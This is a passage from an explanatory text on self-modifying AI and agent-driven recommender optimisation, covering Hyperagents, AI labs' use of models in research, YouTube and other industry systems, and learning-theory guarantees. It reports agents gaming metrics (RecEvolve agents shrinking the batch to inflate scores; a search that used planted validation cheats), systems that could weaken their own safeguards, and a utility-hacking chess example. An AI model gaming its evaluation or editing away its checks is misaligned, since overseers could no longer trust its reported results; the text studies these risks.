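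Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed both restrictions in *Hyperagents*. Jenny Zhang, the lead author, was also a co-first author of the DGM paper. A hyperagent is one program that combines a *task agent*, which does the work, and a *meta agent*, which edits the whole program, including itself. The first meta agent is deliberately simple. It receives the instruction "Modify any part of the codebase", the location of past results and the number of rounds left.

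On the full Polyglot benchmark, the hyperagents' score rose from 0.084 to 0.267. This is comparable to the DGM's 0.307, so the editable meta agent brought no clear advantage in coding. The researchers then set two other tasks. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper. In the robot task, it writes the reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot. During development the goal was to make the robot walk, but in the final test it was to raise the robot's body as high as possible. The scores are medians of five runs on test tasks that the agents never saw during development:

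| Version | Paper review | Robot task |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Original meta agent makes every edit | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM that people adapted to the tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing solution written by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates the improvement, because the starting agent scored zero for answering in the wrong format. In one run, an agent that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time, so an agent that only gets the format right should score about 0.5. The 95% confidence interval for the hyperagents, 0.590 to 0.750, also includes the existing solution's 0.630. In the robot task, the hyperagents nearly always found rewards that made the robot jump, while the adapted DGM often found only rewards that made it stand tall.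 Even so, the hyperagents' lead over the adapted DGM was not statistically significant on either task.

Zhang and colleagues report significant differences from the three weaker versions (p < 0.05), but five runs are very few for this. If the tests compared runs in pairs, an exact two-sided test couldn't give a p-value below 0.0625, so the researchers presumably used a one-sided or approximate test.

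### Did the editing improve?

A transfer experiment gives stronger evidence that the meta agents had become better at editing. Zhang and colleagues gave hyperagents from the paper-review and robot runs a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent, so that it could improve the task agent but not itself, and measured how much the test score rose over 50 rounds.

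Nearly all the benefit of experience came from the meta agent. The median gain was 0.0 with the original meta agent and task agent and 0.630 with the experienced hyperagents. An experienced meta agent working on the original task agent achieved 0.620, while the original meta agent working on an experienced task agent achieved 0.100.

The starting score was again zero because of the answer format, so some of the gain came from fixing the format. The experience also gave the hyperagents more of a head start than a higher final level. When the researchers let the meta agents edit themselves again for 200 rounds, the experienced ones reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch 0.610, which is not a significant difference.

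The changes to the meta agents are recognisable as good engineering practice. They added a program that recorded scores across generations and calculated whether they were rising, and a memory file for conclusions and plans. One entry in the file contains a recommendation to combine generation 55, which predicted 63% of decisions correctly but rejected too many papers, with generation 64, which was better balanced. According to a later entry, generation 66 had overcorrected and was accepting 94% of papers. The next edit added explicit grounds for rejection.

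### What hyperagents could not change

Zhang and colleagues kept the evaluator, the tasks, the language model, the number of rounds and the rule for choosing parents out of the hyperagents' reach. They did this partly for safety, partly to prevent agents from tampering with their scores, and partly to keep the runs comparable. The rule gives each agent a weight:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10 × (score − *m*))) × 1/(1 + number of offspring)

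where *m* is the average of the three best scores in the archive. Suppose *m* is 0.40. An agent that scores 0.40 and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that scores only 0.30 but has no offspring gets 0.27 × 1 = 0.27, so the rule is nearly three times as likely to choose it.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers also let the agents edit the rule for choosing parents. The rule began as random choice, and in every run the agents soon replaced it with a version of the *upper confidence bound*, a standard method that gives a bonus to options the search has seldom tried. The average score over the two tasks was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the researchers' own carefully designed rule, but none of the differences was significant. The agents still couldn't change how the evaluator scored them.

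Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed tasks and evaluator may have caused this, and say their results don't establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

### AI laboratories

Hyperagents keep the same language model throughout, whereas AI laboratories replace theirs every few months and increasingly use the old models to help build the new ones. Anthropic says its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026.

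Claude edits the training code of its successors, not its own. Once a model is in use, changing the training code doesn't change its parameters. But the next model may be a better programmer, and it will then edit the code for the model after that. A single Claude model therefore doesn't fit the definition of a self-referential system, but a laboratory as a whole does, with people as a large part of R.

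Public tests show that models can do more of this work than before. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which an AI system must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had practically solved the benchmark. But reproducing a result is easier than deciding what to study, so these scores are weak evidence of how much research a model can direct.

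In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so any errors they share with Claude could distort the result. Claude's share of the progress could also be smaller than the share of work it leads, if people keep the hardest parts. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI.

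These findings are compatible because speeding up one part of a process leaves the other parts as slow as before. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project still takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its original time, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. This is Amdahl's law, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has encountered this limit. As Claude writes more, human code review has become the slowest step.

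The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* summarises three futures that Anthropic considers possible. Progress could stall, which the company thinks unlikely because it sees no sign of a slowdown. It could continue while people still set the direction, which is the path Anthropic believes it is on. Or AI systems could take over the whole cycle of improvement. Code review is one place where the second path could turn into the third. The obvious way to remove the bottleneck there is to let models do more of the reviewing, which would also give them control over part of the selection rule.

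## Recommenders whose training code is changed by AI agents

People write the reward, architecture and update rule of Netflix's recommender, but at YouTube AI agents have rewritten all three, and their changes have gone into the live product. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, by five Google engineers, describes this process for the model that ranks videos on YouTube's watch page. The model learns to predict the long-term reward of a ranking, and training it takes hours.

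YouTube judges the model by a few business measures, which the engineers call north star metrics. These become visible only after days or weeks of testing on real users, so ordinary training can't optimise them directly and lowers a loss instead. The agents search for the training code that produces the model with the best results on the business measures. This is the two-loop search used in meta-learning, with a language model writing the candidate training code in the outer loop.

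### Two agents and a journal

The *offline agent* runs every day and wakes every five minutes. Each time, it can propose changes, start training runs on the latest day's data, or score finished runs. It uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, with separate instructions for the optimiser, the architecture and the reward. The engineers divided the work because an agent that had to read the whole codebase began to produce false information at around 400,000 tokens.

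Each proposal consists of a short explanation and an edit, typically about ten lines in a model definition of about a thousand. When asked for the complete file, the language model left out settings or made syntax errors. It also tended to propose small changes, such as a learning rate of 0.1 and then one of 0.11. The engineers now ask for a set number of proposals of each kind: those that explore, those that refine earlier successes and those that innovate.

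The *online agent* ranks the candidates once a day to decide which to test on users. Those that newly enter the top few get a full training run and a share of live traffic in an A/B test. Candidates that stay in the top few keep their traffic, and the agent ends the tests of those that drop out.

Both agents read a shared *experiment journal*, which lists every configuration tried, its offline score and any live results. The live results let the offline agent avoid changes that score well offline but have failed with users. The journal made a large difference in a comparison on the optimiser task, with six runs of 70 ideas per version. The standard agent reached a normalised loss of −0.84 (lower is better), while an agent without the history reached 1.05. A smaller Gemini model reached 0.85. The engineers also say it is critical to tell the agent that it is an expert, but the evidence for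 that is weak because the loss without this line was −0.52, with a confidence interval that overlaps almost completely with the standard agent's.

### What the agents changed

The agent switched the optimiser from Adagrad with a step size of 0.1 to RMSprop with a step size of 0.005. Both divide each slope by a measure of how large that parameter's slopes have been, as Adam does. Adagrad divides by the square root of the sum of all past squared slopes, so its steps keep shrinking. RMSprop replaces the sum with a running average, so its steps needn't shrink. If a slope were always 1, Adagrad's steps would fall from 0.1 to 0.1/√400 = 0.005 by the 400th and keep falling, while RMSprop's, leaving out momentum, would settle at 0.005.

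The agent changed the architecture by replacing one of two stacked layers with a *gated path*, in which two small layers read the same input. One produces 32 values and the other 32 gates between 0 and 1, and the network multiplies each value by its gate. A value of 2.0 with a gate of 0.1 becomes 0.2, so the network can learn to weaken a signal for some inputs and pass it on for others. The removed layer had 128 × 128 = 16,384 weights, while the two new ones have 2 × 128 × 32 = 8,192 in total.

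To find a new reward, the agent first queried YouTube's user logs, testing ideas such as whether people watch shared videos for longer. The old reward had the form (A + B) × C, and the agent multiplied it by a new factor that reflects whether the person is actively engaging with content on the site. Google has removed the details from the published code, but what remains has roughly this shape:

new factor = the larger of a minimum and 1 − *x*/*c*

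Here *x* is presumably a measure of inactivity and *c* a constant. If *c* were 10 and the minimum 0.2, an *x* of 3 would reduce a reward of 5 to 3.5, and an *x* of 20 would reduce it to 1.

The table gives the effect of each launched change, with 95% confidence intervals, on one measure for all of YouTube and another for the watch page. Google doesn't name either measure.

| Change | Across YouTube | On the page |
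|---|---|---|
| Adagrad to RMSprop | +0.06% (0.03 to 0.09) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| Training 4 times as fast | −0.01% (−0.05 to 0.03) | +0.06% (−0.02 to 0.13) |
| Training twice as fast again | +0.01% (−0.03 to 0.05) | +0.09% (0.04 to 0.15) |
| Gated path | +0.06% (0.02 to 0.11) | +0.14% (0.08 to 0.21) |
| Refined gates | −0.02% (−0.05 to 0.01) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| New reward | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% (0.13 to 0.22) |
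| Retuned reward settings | +0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21% (0.13 to 0.29) |

Four of the seven changes clearly helped YouTube as a whole. The two that sped up training were only required not to make results worse. The refined gates helped the page but produced no detectable gain across YouTube, so some of the page's gain may have come from activity that moved from elsewhere on the site. The same agents worked on a second part of YouTube with different data and another model, where a new architecture raised the local measure by 1.10% (0.98 to 1.22).

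These effects look small but are typical of a mature recommender. On average, the agents' launches beat 64% of the manual launches of the previous six months on the YouTube-wide measure and 73% on the page's own measure. These are Google's own figures, and they may somewhat overstate the agents' performance, because the agents tested far more candidates than people did and so had more chances to find one that scored well by luck.

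The agents ran about 100 experiments a week, compared with 1 to 10 in the manual workflow. Google says each experiment took no engineering time, compared with one to ten hours or more when done manually. Language-model tokens cost about $20,000 over six months, which at that pace would be less than $10 per experiment. Computing is probably the larger cost, because training a candidate costs the same whether an agent or an engineer proposed it, and 100 candidates need ten times as much computing as 10.

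### When the reward itself changes

As long as the agents change only the optimiser or the architecture, the reward stays the same, and a lower loss means the model predicts that reward better. Once they edit the reward, losses from before and after the edit are no longer comparable.

Suppose three videos deserve rewards of 2, 4 and 6, and the model predicts 3, 4 and 5. The average squared error is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67. If the rewards and the model's predictions are all halved, the error falls to (0.25 + 0 + 0.25)/3 = 0.17, but the model ranks the videos exactly as before. If every reward were zero, a model could predict them perfectly and reach the lowest possible loss, but it would learn nothing. In the Google engineers' less extreme example, a reward for clicks alone gives a lower loss than a reward for clicks and satisfaction together, because clicks are easier to predict.

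The offline agent therefore can't use the loss to choose between rewards. Instead, it uses a proxy that stays the same whichever reward the model trained on, such as how closely the model's predictions track *long watches* (views that last beyond a set duration). This makes the rewards comparable, but a reward based on something else, such as good answers to a survey, might score badly on long watches even if users preferred the result.

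The A/B test provides a further check. In one case the agents had no offline score and relied on the A/B test alone, tuning four settings of the reward in two weeks. Engineers had spent months trying and failing to find settings that improved both the YouTube-wide measure and the page's own.

When agents can edit a measure of success, they need another measure that they can't edit to compare its versions. At YouTube, the final measures are the north star metrics, which people chose. If the agents could edit those too, nobody could tell from the journal whether the recommender had improved.

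Agents can also make a comparison invalid without changing the reward. *RecEvolve* (Pan, Rungta and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that work on another Google recommender, which picks candidates from a large catalogue for later ranking. Like the film-rating predictor, it represents the user and the item as two vectors and matches them. It learns by picking the right item from those in the same training batch. In one session the agents cut the batch from about 8,000 examples to about 1,000, and the scores rose although the model was no better. The test had become easier, because a random guess is right about once in 1,000 tries with the smaller batch, compared with about once in 8,000 with the larger one. People noticed and restored the old version.

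### What people still do at YouTube

Engineers give the offline agent its first research idea and, at the end, review the metrics the online agent has collected. The steps in between can run without the engineers.

The online agent's guardrails are instructions in its prompt, such as "Keep Metric#3 ≤ +1%". They hold only if the language model follows them, whereas software enforces Netflix's business rules. This makes the engineers' final review more important.

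### Similar systems at other companies

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has agents that change ranking formulas and model architectures. *AgentX* (2026), by the team that built them, follows 374 of their ideas over three weeks. Of these, 106 passed review, 100 reached live tests and 10 did well enough to launch. Of the rejected ideas, 65% failed because they needed a parameter that another experiment was already using.

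The team also compared one copy of the system with one engineer. The copy ran about 12 experiments at a time, compared with the engineer's 1.5, but only 2.7% of its ideas led to a launch, compared with 5.1% of the engineer's. Because it ran more experiments, the copy still added 3.7 times as much user time in the app per week as the engineer did, by the team's estimate.

People at Kuaishou can approve, revise, defer or reject an idea before an agent writes the code. Agents may change only parameters on an approved list, and each change goes to a small part of the traffic first. If a live test severely harms a guardrail metric, the system blocks the change. If the harm is moderate, people review the change and can still approve it if the gain is large enough.

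When the agents work on model architectures, they must also state in advance how a change is supposed to work and what the training logs should show if it does. In one case, an agent added a gate of the form *x* × tanh(*Vx*), and accuracy rose slightly. The logs showed that the gate had stayed close to zero throughout training because *V* started out so small. The gate had not caused the gain, so the system did not record a success. The agent then tried *x* × (1 + tanh(*Vx*)), which passes *x* through almost unchanged when *V* is small. The gain was seven times as large, and the logs matched the explanation.

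Tencent, another Chinese technology company, applies a similar check before training. In *NOVA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), agents edit an advertising recommender's network, input features and training losses, and language models reject candidates that break known rules. The check is meant to catch code that runs without errors but does the wrong thing, for example by leaking the answer into the model's input.

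The system's task was to add designs from research papers to the production model. It produced a worthwhile improvement in offline accuracy in 51.7% of rounds, compared with 28.3% for the best rival agent. In one series, an extra loss compared predictions with the labels of the wrong objective, yet it passed every check. The agents looked for a fault only after the results were disappointing, and then added a rule against it. The corrected model raised the value of sales by 1.25% to 2.02%, depending on the objective, in a six-day test on 5% of traffic.

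NOVA has one mode in which a person must confirm each plan and its code, and another in which the search runs without confirmation. Liu and colleagues also mention Meta's Ranking Engineer Agent, which works on experiments in ads ranking.

A second Meta system, which Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auto-RecSys*, handles models that can take days to train. In interactive mode, it stops for a person at four points: choosing the idea, reviewing the code, submitting the training job and reviewing the results. In autonomous mode, it runs without these stops. The Meta team considers autonomous operation safer as the system accumulates notes on what works. But most of those notes are about getting jobs to run, such as which hardware is stable, and a job can run without errors even if its objective is badly chosen.

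RecEvolve has the most explicit selection rule of the group. It keeps a change only if the main offline metric beats the best so far by a set margin and the other metrics stay above their thresholds. Otherwise it restores the previous code. In about two days it completed 41 training runs and raised the main metric from 0.4796 to 0.5751. More than half of that gain came from changing the objective to give more weight to videos that people had watched for longer. In a live test the final model raised user satisfaction by 3.77%, though Pan and colleagues give no confidence interval. The agents then ran out of good ideas, and in long sessions they sometimes retested changes that had already failed.

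| System | What agents may edit | What the system checks | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Optimiser, architecture, reward | Loss or a proxy, then live metrics | Engineers review the final metrics |
| AgentX | Ranking formulas, architectures | Approved parameters, code, live metrics and guardrails | People approve ideas and review flagged tests |
| NOVA | Network, features, training losses | Meaning of the code, local tests, offline accuracy | A person in one mode, nobody during the search in the other |
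| RecEvolve | Architecture, objective, training settings | Main metric and thresholds for the others | A fixed rule, with people watching |
| Auto-RecSys | Model code and configuration | Validation runs and training results | People at four points, or nobody in autonomous mode |

### Agents that revise their own workflow

Gao, Mou and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the Chinese delivery and services company Meituan, add an outer loop in *DualEvolve*. In the inner loop, which resembles the systems above, agents rewrite a recommender's architecture, loss, optimiser and training loop. The outer loop rewrites the agents' working rules, such as when to abandon a line of research or keep refining a model that is still improving.

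The outer loop needs its own measure of success, because an experiment's result doesn't reliably show how well it was run. After each round a language model, GLM-5.2, reads the record and grades the quality of the decisions, the rigour of the experiments, the depth of the analysis and the novelty of the ideas. The system can then edit one of two kinds of rule or leave both alone. It chooses by *Thompson sampling*, which means it keeps a probability distribution for how useful each option is, draws a random value from each and takes the option with the highest value. This method usually picks options that look useful but still sometimes tries uncertain ones.

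The test that decides which recommender to keep is out of the agents' reach. The gain in validation score must exceed

noise floor × (1 + 0.5 × extra training cost)

With a noise floor of 0.0020, a model that costs twice as much to train has an extra cost of 1 and must gain more than 0.0030. The data loading, the evaluation and the language model's own weights also stay fixed.

Gao and colleagues used only public datasets, one of film ratings from MovieLens and three of Amazon reviews. They tested four types of recommender on each dataset, which gave 16 settings. In each test, the model ranked one item that the person had chosen against 99 random ones. DualEvolve beat the original models and two other agent systems on all four measures in every setting. On average, it placed the right item in the top five 7.6% more often than DeepEvolve, the stronger of the two other agent systems.

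That sweep comes from a single search per system in each setting. When the researchers repeated the searches three times in three of the settings, the lead remained. They did not test on live users, and the recommenders chose among 100 items, which is much easier than choosing from a full catalogue.

To see what rewriting the rules contributes, they also ran a version with the rules frozen. The figures are the share of cases in which the right item made the top five:

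| Setting | Original model | Rules frozen | Rules editable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby products, graph-based model | 21.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| CDs and vinyl, sequence model | 47.2% | 56.1% | 56.9% |

Freezing the rules removed more than four-fifths of the improvement on baby products but less than a tenth on CDs and vinyl. Two settings are too few to show which result is typical. GLM-5.2, whose grades guide the rewriting, agreed with the majority of human graders on 83% of judgements. Much of that agreement would arise by chance, and it scored 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

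In a separate test, Gao and colleagues planted four ways to cheat in the validation software. The agents used none of them in 112 models when told about none or only two of them. When the prompt described all four and permitted them, one of two searches cheated in 25 of its 28 models. That search's top-scoring model scored 1.70 on a measure with a maximum of 1, and it didn't run in the software without the planted cheats.

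AgentX also revises its agents' instructions. It runs the old and new instructions on the same tasks and keeps the new ones only if they score better. Over five rounds, the score of its idea-generating agent rose from 75% to 98%, though a language model did the grading and the tasks changed between rounds. Auto-RecSys rewrites its "playbooks" of successful procedures and known dead ends after each experiment.

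### Where these systems belong

All of these systems fit the definition of rewriting a learning procedure, because the results of training determine the code for later training. At YouTube, most of what training depends on can change, including the update rule, the architecture and the objective. A language model writes the changes, so nobody can calculate the next one from the journal.

It is less clear who set the selection rule at YouTube. People chose the metrics and ranked them by importance, but the online agent decides how to weigh them when it ranks candidates, without a fixed formula. An engineer can say in advance what any change kept by RecEvolve must have achieved, but at YouTube can say this only of changes that have passed the final review.

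The recommenders are not self-referential. Gemini edits YouTube's recommender, but a better recommender doesn't make Gemini a better editor. DualEvolve comes closer because it also edits the rules that shape how its agents propose changes. This gives it one more editable level, but the grading, the set of options and the method of choosing among them stay fixed.

### Was the company always the learner?

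A sceptic could say that none of this is new, and that agents have only taken over some of the work people already did. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* acknowledges that human researchers did the same search before the agents. Netflix's engineers still do. On this view, a company as a whole has always used results to rewrite its learning procedure, and it could even change how it did the rewriting by hiring different people or adopting a new kind of test.

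The sceptic is right about the definition. If the system is defined as the whole company, it has always included the engineers who change the training code, so YouTube did not become a self-rewriting system when it started using the agents.

The handover to agents still matters, because engineers who write changes can also explain them, object to them and refuse to launch them. Once agents write the changes, someone else has to do those things, and at a much higher pace. A team that runs ten experiments a week can discuss each one, but at 100 a week, spending 15 minutes on each would take 25 hours.

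An engineer also knows a lot that the metrics don't measure. If an engineer cut the batch size and the scores jumped, they would probably suspect the test, because they were trying to build a better recommender, not just raise the scores. RecEvolve's agents had only the scores and whatever their instructions included about the aim. This is a difference of degree, because engineers also sometimes mistake higher scores for a better recommender, and managers sometimes reward them for it.

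The agents are easier to follow in one respect, because YouTube's journal records every configuration they tried, including the failures, and engineers can rerun an agent with the same history and a different prompt. Few companies have as complete a record of what their engineers tried. But the agent writes its explanation for each edit before the test, so the explanation is weaker evidence than it looks. As with Kuaishou's dead gate, a change can have a sensible explanation and produce a measured gain for an unrelated reason.

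## What can be proved about each kind of learner

A mathematical guarantee can cover every possible set of data, as long as its assumptions hold, whereas an A/B test measures only how one version of a recommender did with one group of users. Two guarantees are standard for learners with a fixed learning procedure. One limits how much worse a learner does over time than the best fixed parameters would have done. The other limits the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data.

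### Regret

Suppose a learner works in rounds. In round *t* it commits to parameters *w*ₜ, then new data arrive and it incurs a loss ℓₜ(*w*ₜ). Its *regret* after *T* rounds compares its total loss with that of *b*, the single setting that would have done best over all the rounds:

regret = sum of ℓₜ(*w*ₜ) − sum of ℓₜ(*b*)

Online gradient descent takes one gradient step after each round, as the film-rating predictor does after each rating. In 2003 the computer scientist Martin Zinkevich proved that its regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. If the starting parameters are within a distance *D* of *b*, no gradient is longer than *G*, and the step size is *D*/(*G*√*T*), then

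regret ≤ *D* × *G* × √*T*

If *D* and *G* are both 1, regret is at most 10 after 100 rounds (0.1 per round) and at most 100 after 10,000 rounds (0.01 per round). These bounds hold even if an opponent picks each round's data after seeing the parameters.

The proof tracks the squared distance between the parameters and *b*. With step size γ, each round changes it by at most

−2γ × (ℓₜ(*w*ₜ) − ℓₜ(*b*)) + γ²*G*²

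So when the learner does much worse than *b* in a round, the step brings it closer to *b*. Its squared distance from *b* starts at *D*² or less and can't fall below zero, so the learner can't do much worse than *b* very often. Adding up the rounds gives a regret of at most *D*²/(2γ) + γ*G*²*T*/2, and the step size above makes this bound as small as possible.

The proof needs a convex loss and an update rule that stays the same. The film-rating predictor's loss is convex if only a user vector changes, but not if the film vectors change too. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) point out in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that regret guarantees assume a specified update rule and a specified set of models. A system that could edit its own step size might set it to zero, and its regret could then grow in proportion to *T*.

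### Capacity

A *model family* is the set of models that a learning procedure chooses from. The usual measure of its capacity is the *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. This is the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible way.

When the program that classifies numbers by the sign of a polynomial uses a straight line, it can label two points in all four ways, but it can't label three points +, −, + from left to right. The VC dimension of straight lines is therefore 2.

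Suppose a family has VC dimension *K*, and the training data are *n* independent examples from one fixed distribution. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the family satisfies

|true error − training error| ≤ *c* × √((*K* + log(1/δ))/*n*)

where *c* is the same constant for all families and distributions. If *c* were 1, then with 500 examples and δ = 5% the gap would be at most 0.10 for straight lines and 0.21 for a family with a VC dimension of 20. Halving the gap takes four times as much data.

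The bound has to cover every model in the family because training selects a model for its performance on the training data. A guarantee for one model chosen in advance would not apply to the model that training selects.

### Why a deep recommender falls outside both guarantees

The regret bound doesn't apply to GenPage because its loss is not convex in its parameters. GenPage has 200 million parameters, and a deep network's VC dimension is usually at least as large as its number of parameters. With *c* = 1, guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 would take about 20 billion independent examples. Netflix's examples aren't independent, since many come from the same members, and members' tastes change.

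The hardest assumption to repair is that the data come from a source the learner doesn't influence. Suppose a recommender estimates that a member will watch show A 60% of the time and show B 50% of the time, but the true figures are 60% and 80%. It always recommends A, so the results keep confirming the 60% estimate and it gets no data about B. Its error on recorded data stays low even though it keeps making the worse choice.

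Even where the regret bound applies, it has a similar weakness, because *b* is the best setting for the data this recommender produced, and a different recommender would have produced different data. Showing some titles at random, as Netflix does with artwork, removes part of the problem.

Deep networks often do far better than worst-case bounds predict, as Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge in their 2025 analysis of self-modification, so these results don't imply that a deep recommender will do badly. The three are more concerned about a learner that can keep enlarging its model family.

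### When the model family can grow

Their theorem concerns a system that accepts an edit to itself whenever the edit immediately raises its own measure of success on a finite amount of evidence. Let *F* be the union of all the model families that the system can reach this way. Learning from any data distribution is possible if, for every target accuracy and level of confidence, some number of examples is enough whatever the distribution is. Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that

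learning from any distribution stays possible ⇔ the VC dimension of *F* is finite

The proof that a finite VC dimension is enough applies the capacity bound once, to the whole of *F*. Every model the system could choose is in *F*, so with enough data each one's training error is close to its true error. If the two errors differ by at most 0.05 for every model, the model with the lowest training error has a true error at most 0.10 higher than that of the best model in *F*, because the chosen model's training error can be up to 0.05 too low and the best model's up to 0.05 too high.

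The other direction has a classical proof. If *F* has infinite VC dimension, then for any number of examples *m* there are 2*m* points that *F* can label in every possible way. Suppose each point's correct label is fixed by a coin flip, and the data are drawn at random from these points. After *m* examples, the learner has seen at most half of the points and can only guess the rest, so on average it is wrong at least a quarter of the time. Yet *F* contains a model that labels every point correctly. Collecting more data doesn't help, because there is such a set of 2*m* points for every larger *m*.

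Capping the VC dimension of each family separately isn't enough. A family with a single model has a VC dimension of 0, but a system that can move freely among all such families can reach every possible model.

Some learning is still possible beyond the boundary. Vapnik's method of *structural risk minimisation* can search polynomials of every degree, but it requires more evidence for higher degrees. Given enough data, it can learn any rule that a polynomial describes, but nobody can say in advance how much is enough, because that depends on the degree of the unknown polynomial.

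Wang, Dorchen and Jin also prove that some systems will cross the boundary through their own edits. They assume that the system can always find an edit that adds capacity without worsening the fit, and that its measure of success includes a bonus for capacity. Few engineers would reward capacity for its own sake, so this result applies to few systems. The researchers add that a system without the bonus can also cross the boundary if its rules let capacity keep growing.

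### Twenty random labels

The polynomial program shows that a good fit means little when capacity is large. A polynomial of degree *d* has *d* + 1 coefficients, which can be chosen to give it any values at *d* + 1 different points. For example, 2*x*² − 1 equals 1, −1 and 1 at −1, 0 and 1, so a polynomial of degree 2 can produce the +, −, + pattern that a line can't. With *d* + 2 points, alternating labels would need *d* + 1 crossings of zero, but a polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d*. The VC dimension is therefore exactly *d* + 1.

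Now take 20 different points and label each by flipping a coin. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible labellings, and a polynomial can fit any labelling that changes sign no more often than its degree:

| Highest degree allowed | Labellings it can fit | Share of all labellings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.004% |
| 5 | 33,328 | 3.2% |
| 9 | 524,288 | 50% |
| 14 | 1,038,504 | 99% |
| 19 | 1,048,576 | 100% |

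Suppose the program starts with a line and accepts any extra term that doesn't worsen the fit. It has an even chance of fitting the random labels perfectly by degree 9, and is certain to by degree 19. Its training error is then zero, but it will still be wrong about half the time on new points, because their labels are coin flips. The perfect fit is no evidence of a pattern, since the program would have achieved it with any labels. A line that fitted all 20 labels would be strong evidence of a pattern, because a line can fit random labels only about once in 26,000 tries.

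Changing the update rule doesn't have this effect. If the program keeps its straight line but replaces gradient descent with Newton's method, it may find the best line sooner, but it can still produce only 40 of the labellings. The same holds if it switches update rules a thousand times. YouTube's change from Adagrad to RMSprop replaced only the update rule, whereas the gated path changed the model family.

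A new update rule can still make results worse. It may fail to find a good model in the family, and a system that tries many update rules on little evidence can overfit its choice of rule. For smooth losses, Wang, Dorchen and Jin bound the average gap between true and training loss for gradient-style updates in terms of *M*, the sum of all the step sizes:

average gap ≤ (2*LG*/*m*) × *M* × e^(β*M*)

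Here *m* is the number of training examples, *L* and *G* limit how steep the loss is, and β limits how sharply it curves. If *L*, *G* and β are all 1 and there are 1,000 examples, the gap is at most 0.005 when *M* = 1. When *M* = 5, the bound is about 1.5, which is uninformative because the loss never exceeds 1. The proof also requires step sizes that would stay the same if one training example changed, so it covers a step size that halves on a fixed schedule but not one that halves when progress stalls.

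### A validation margin and a capacity cap

Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose a safeguard, the *Two-Gate* rule, which accepts an edit only if it passes two tests:

- **Validation margin:** the new model's validation error is lower than the old model's by at least 2ε + τ.
- **Capacity cap:** the new model family lies inside a larger family that people fixed in advance, with a VC dimension of at most *K*.

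Here ε is the most by which validation error can differ from true error for any model under the cap, and τ is the reduction in true error required of each edit. Suppose ε is 0.02, τ is 0.01 and the old model has a validation error of 0.30. The new model must then have a validation error of 0.25 or lower. The old model's true error is at least 0.28 and the new one's is at most 0.27, so the edit lowers true error by at least 0.01. Because every accepted edit does this, the number of edits is limited. If the system starts with a true error of 0.30 and the best model under the cap has a true error of 0.10, it can make at most 20 edits.

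The system can reuse the same validation data for every edit, because the bound covers all models under the cap at once. With *c* = 1 and δ = 5%, an ε of 0.02 requires about 57,500 validation examples for a VC dimension of 20 and about 500 billion for a VC dimension of 200 million. If people instead collect fresh data for each comparison, about 5,500 examples are enough for the same ε, whatever the capacity. An A/B test with new users collects fresh data, which helps explain how companies can test enormous models without calculating their VC dimension. Fresh data can show that an edit helped, but the guarantee about how well training will work afterwards still requires the cap.

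RecEvolve and DualEvolve both use a validation margin, but neither appears to cap capacity. DualEvolve sets a higher threshold for models that use more resources, which discourages growth but doesn't limit it.

The safeguard has limits besides the amount of data. Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that it works for independent examples from a fixed distribution, so a recommender that influences its own data would need a different proof. They also analyse one kind of edit at a time. If one edit can replace the input *x* with a polynomial of degree 3 and another can choose a classifier of degree 3, each respects a cap of 3, but together they can produce a polynomial of degree 9. The cap must therefore apply to everything the edits can produce together, and for real systems people may have only a loose estimate of that capacity.

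The rule also has to be protected from the system. A system that can edit the rule may weaken it, because the rule blocks edits that look useful. Wang, Dorchen and Jin suggest making the rule unchangeable (as Lenat did in EURISKO), enforcing it from outside the system, or requiring every change to it to preserve the cap. They don't claim to have fully solved the problem of how to protect the safeguard itself.

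### When an agent keeps its goal

The capacity theorem says nothing about what a system is trying to achieve. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, asked when an agent that can change its own utility function will keep it. Their answer depends on how the agent calculates the value of its future:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have by then.
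- An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function, but predicts its future actions as if editing itself would not affect them.
- A *realistic* agent uses its present utility function and predicts what its edited self would actually do.

Their example is a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug. By typing a command instead of a move, it can replace its utility function with one that always equals 1. Suppose that good play earns an average of 0.5 per step, careless play earns 0.1, and each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. A steady income is then worth ten times its value per step. Leaving aside the first move, the agents value their options as follows:

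| Agent | Keep the goal | Switch to "always 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 |

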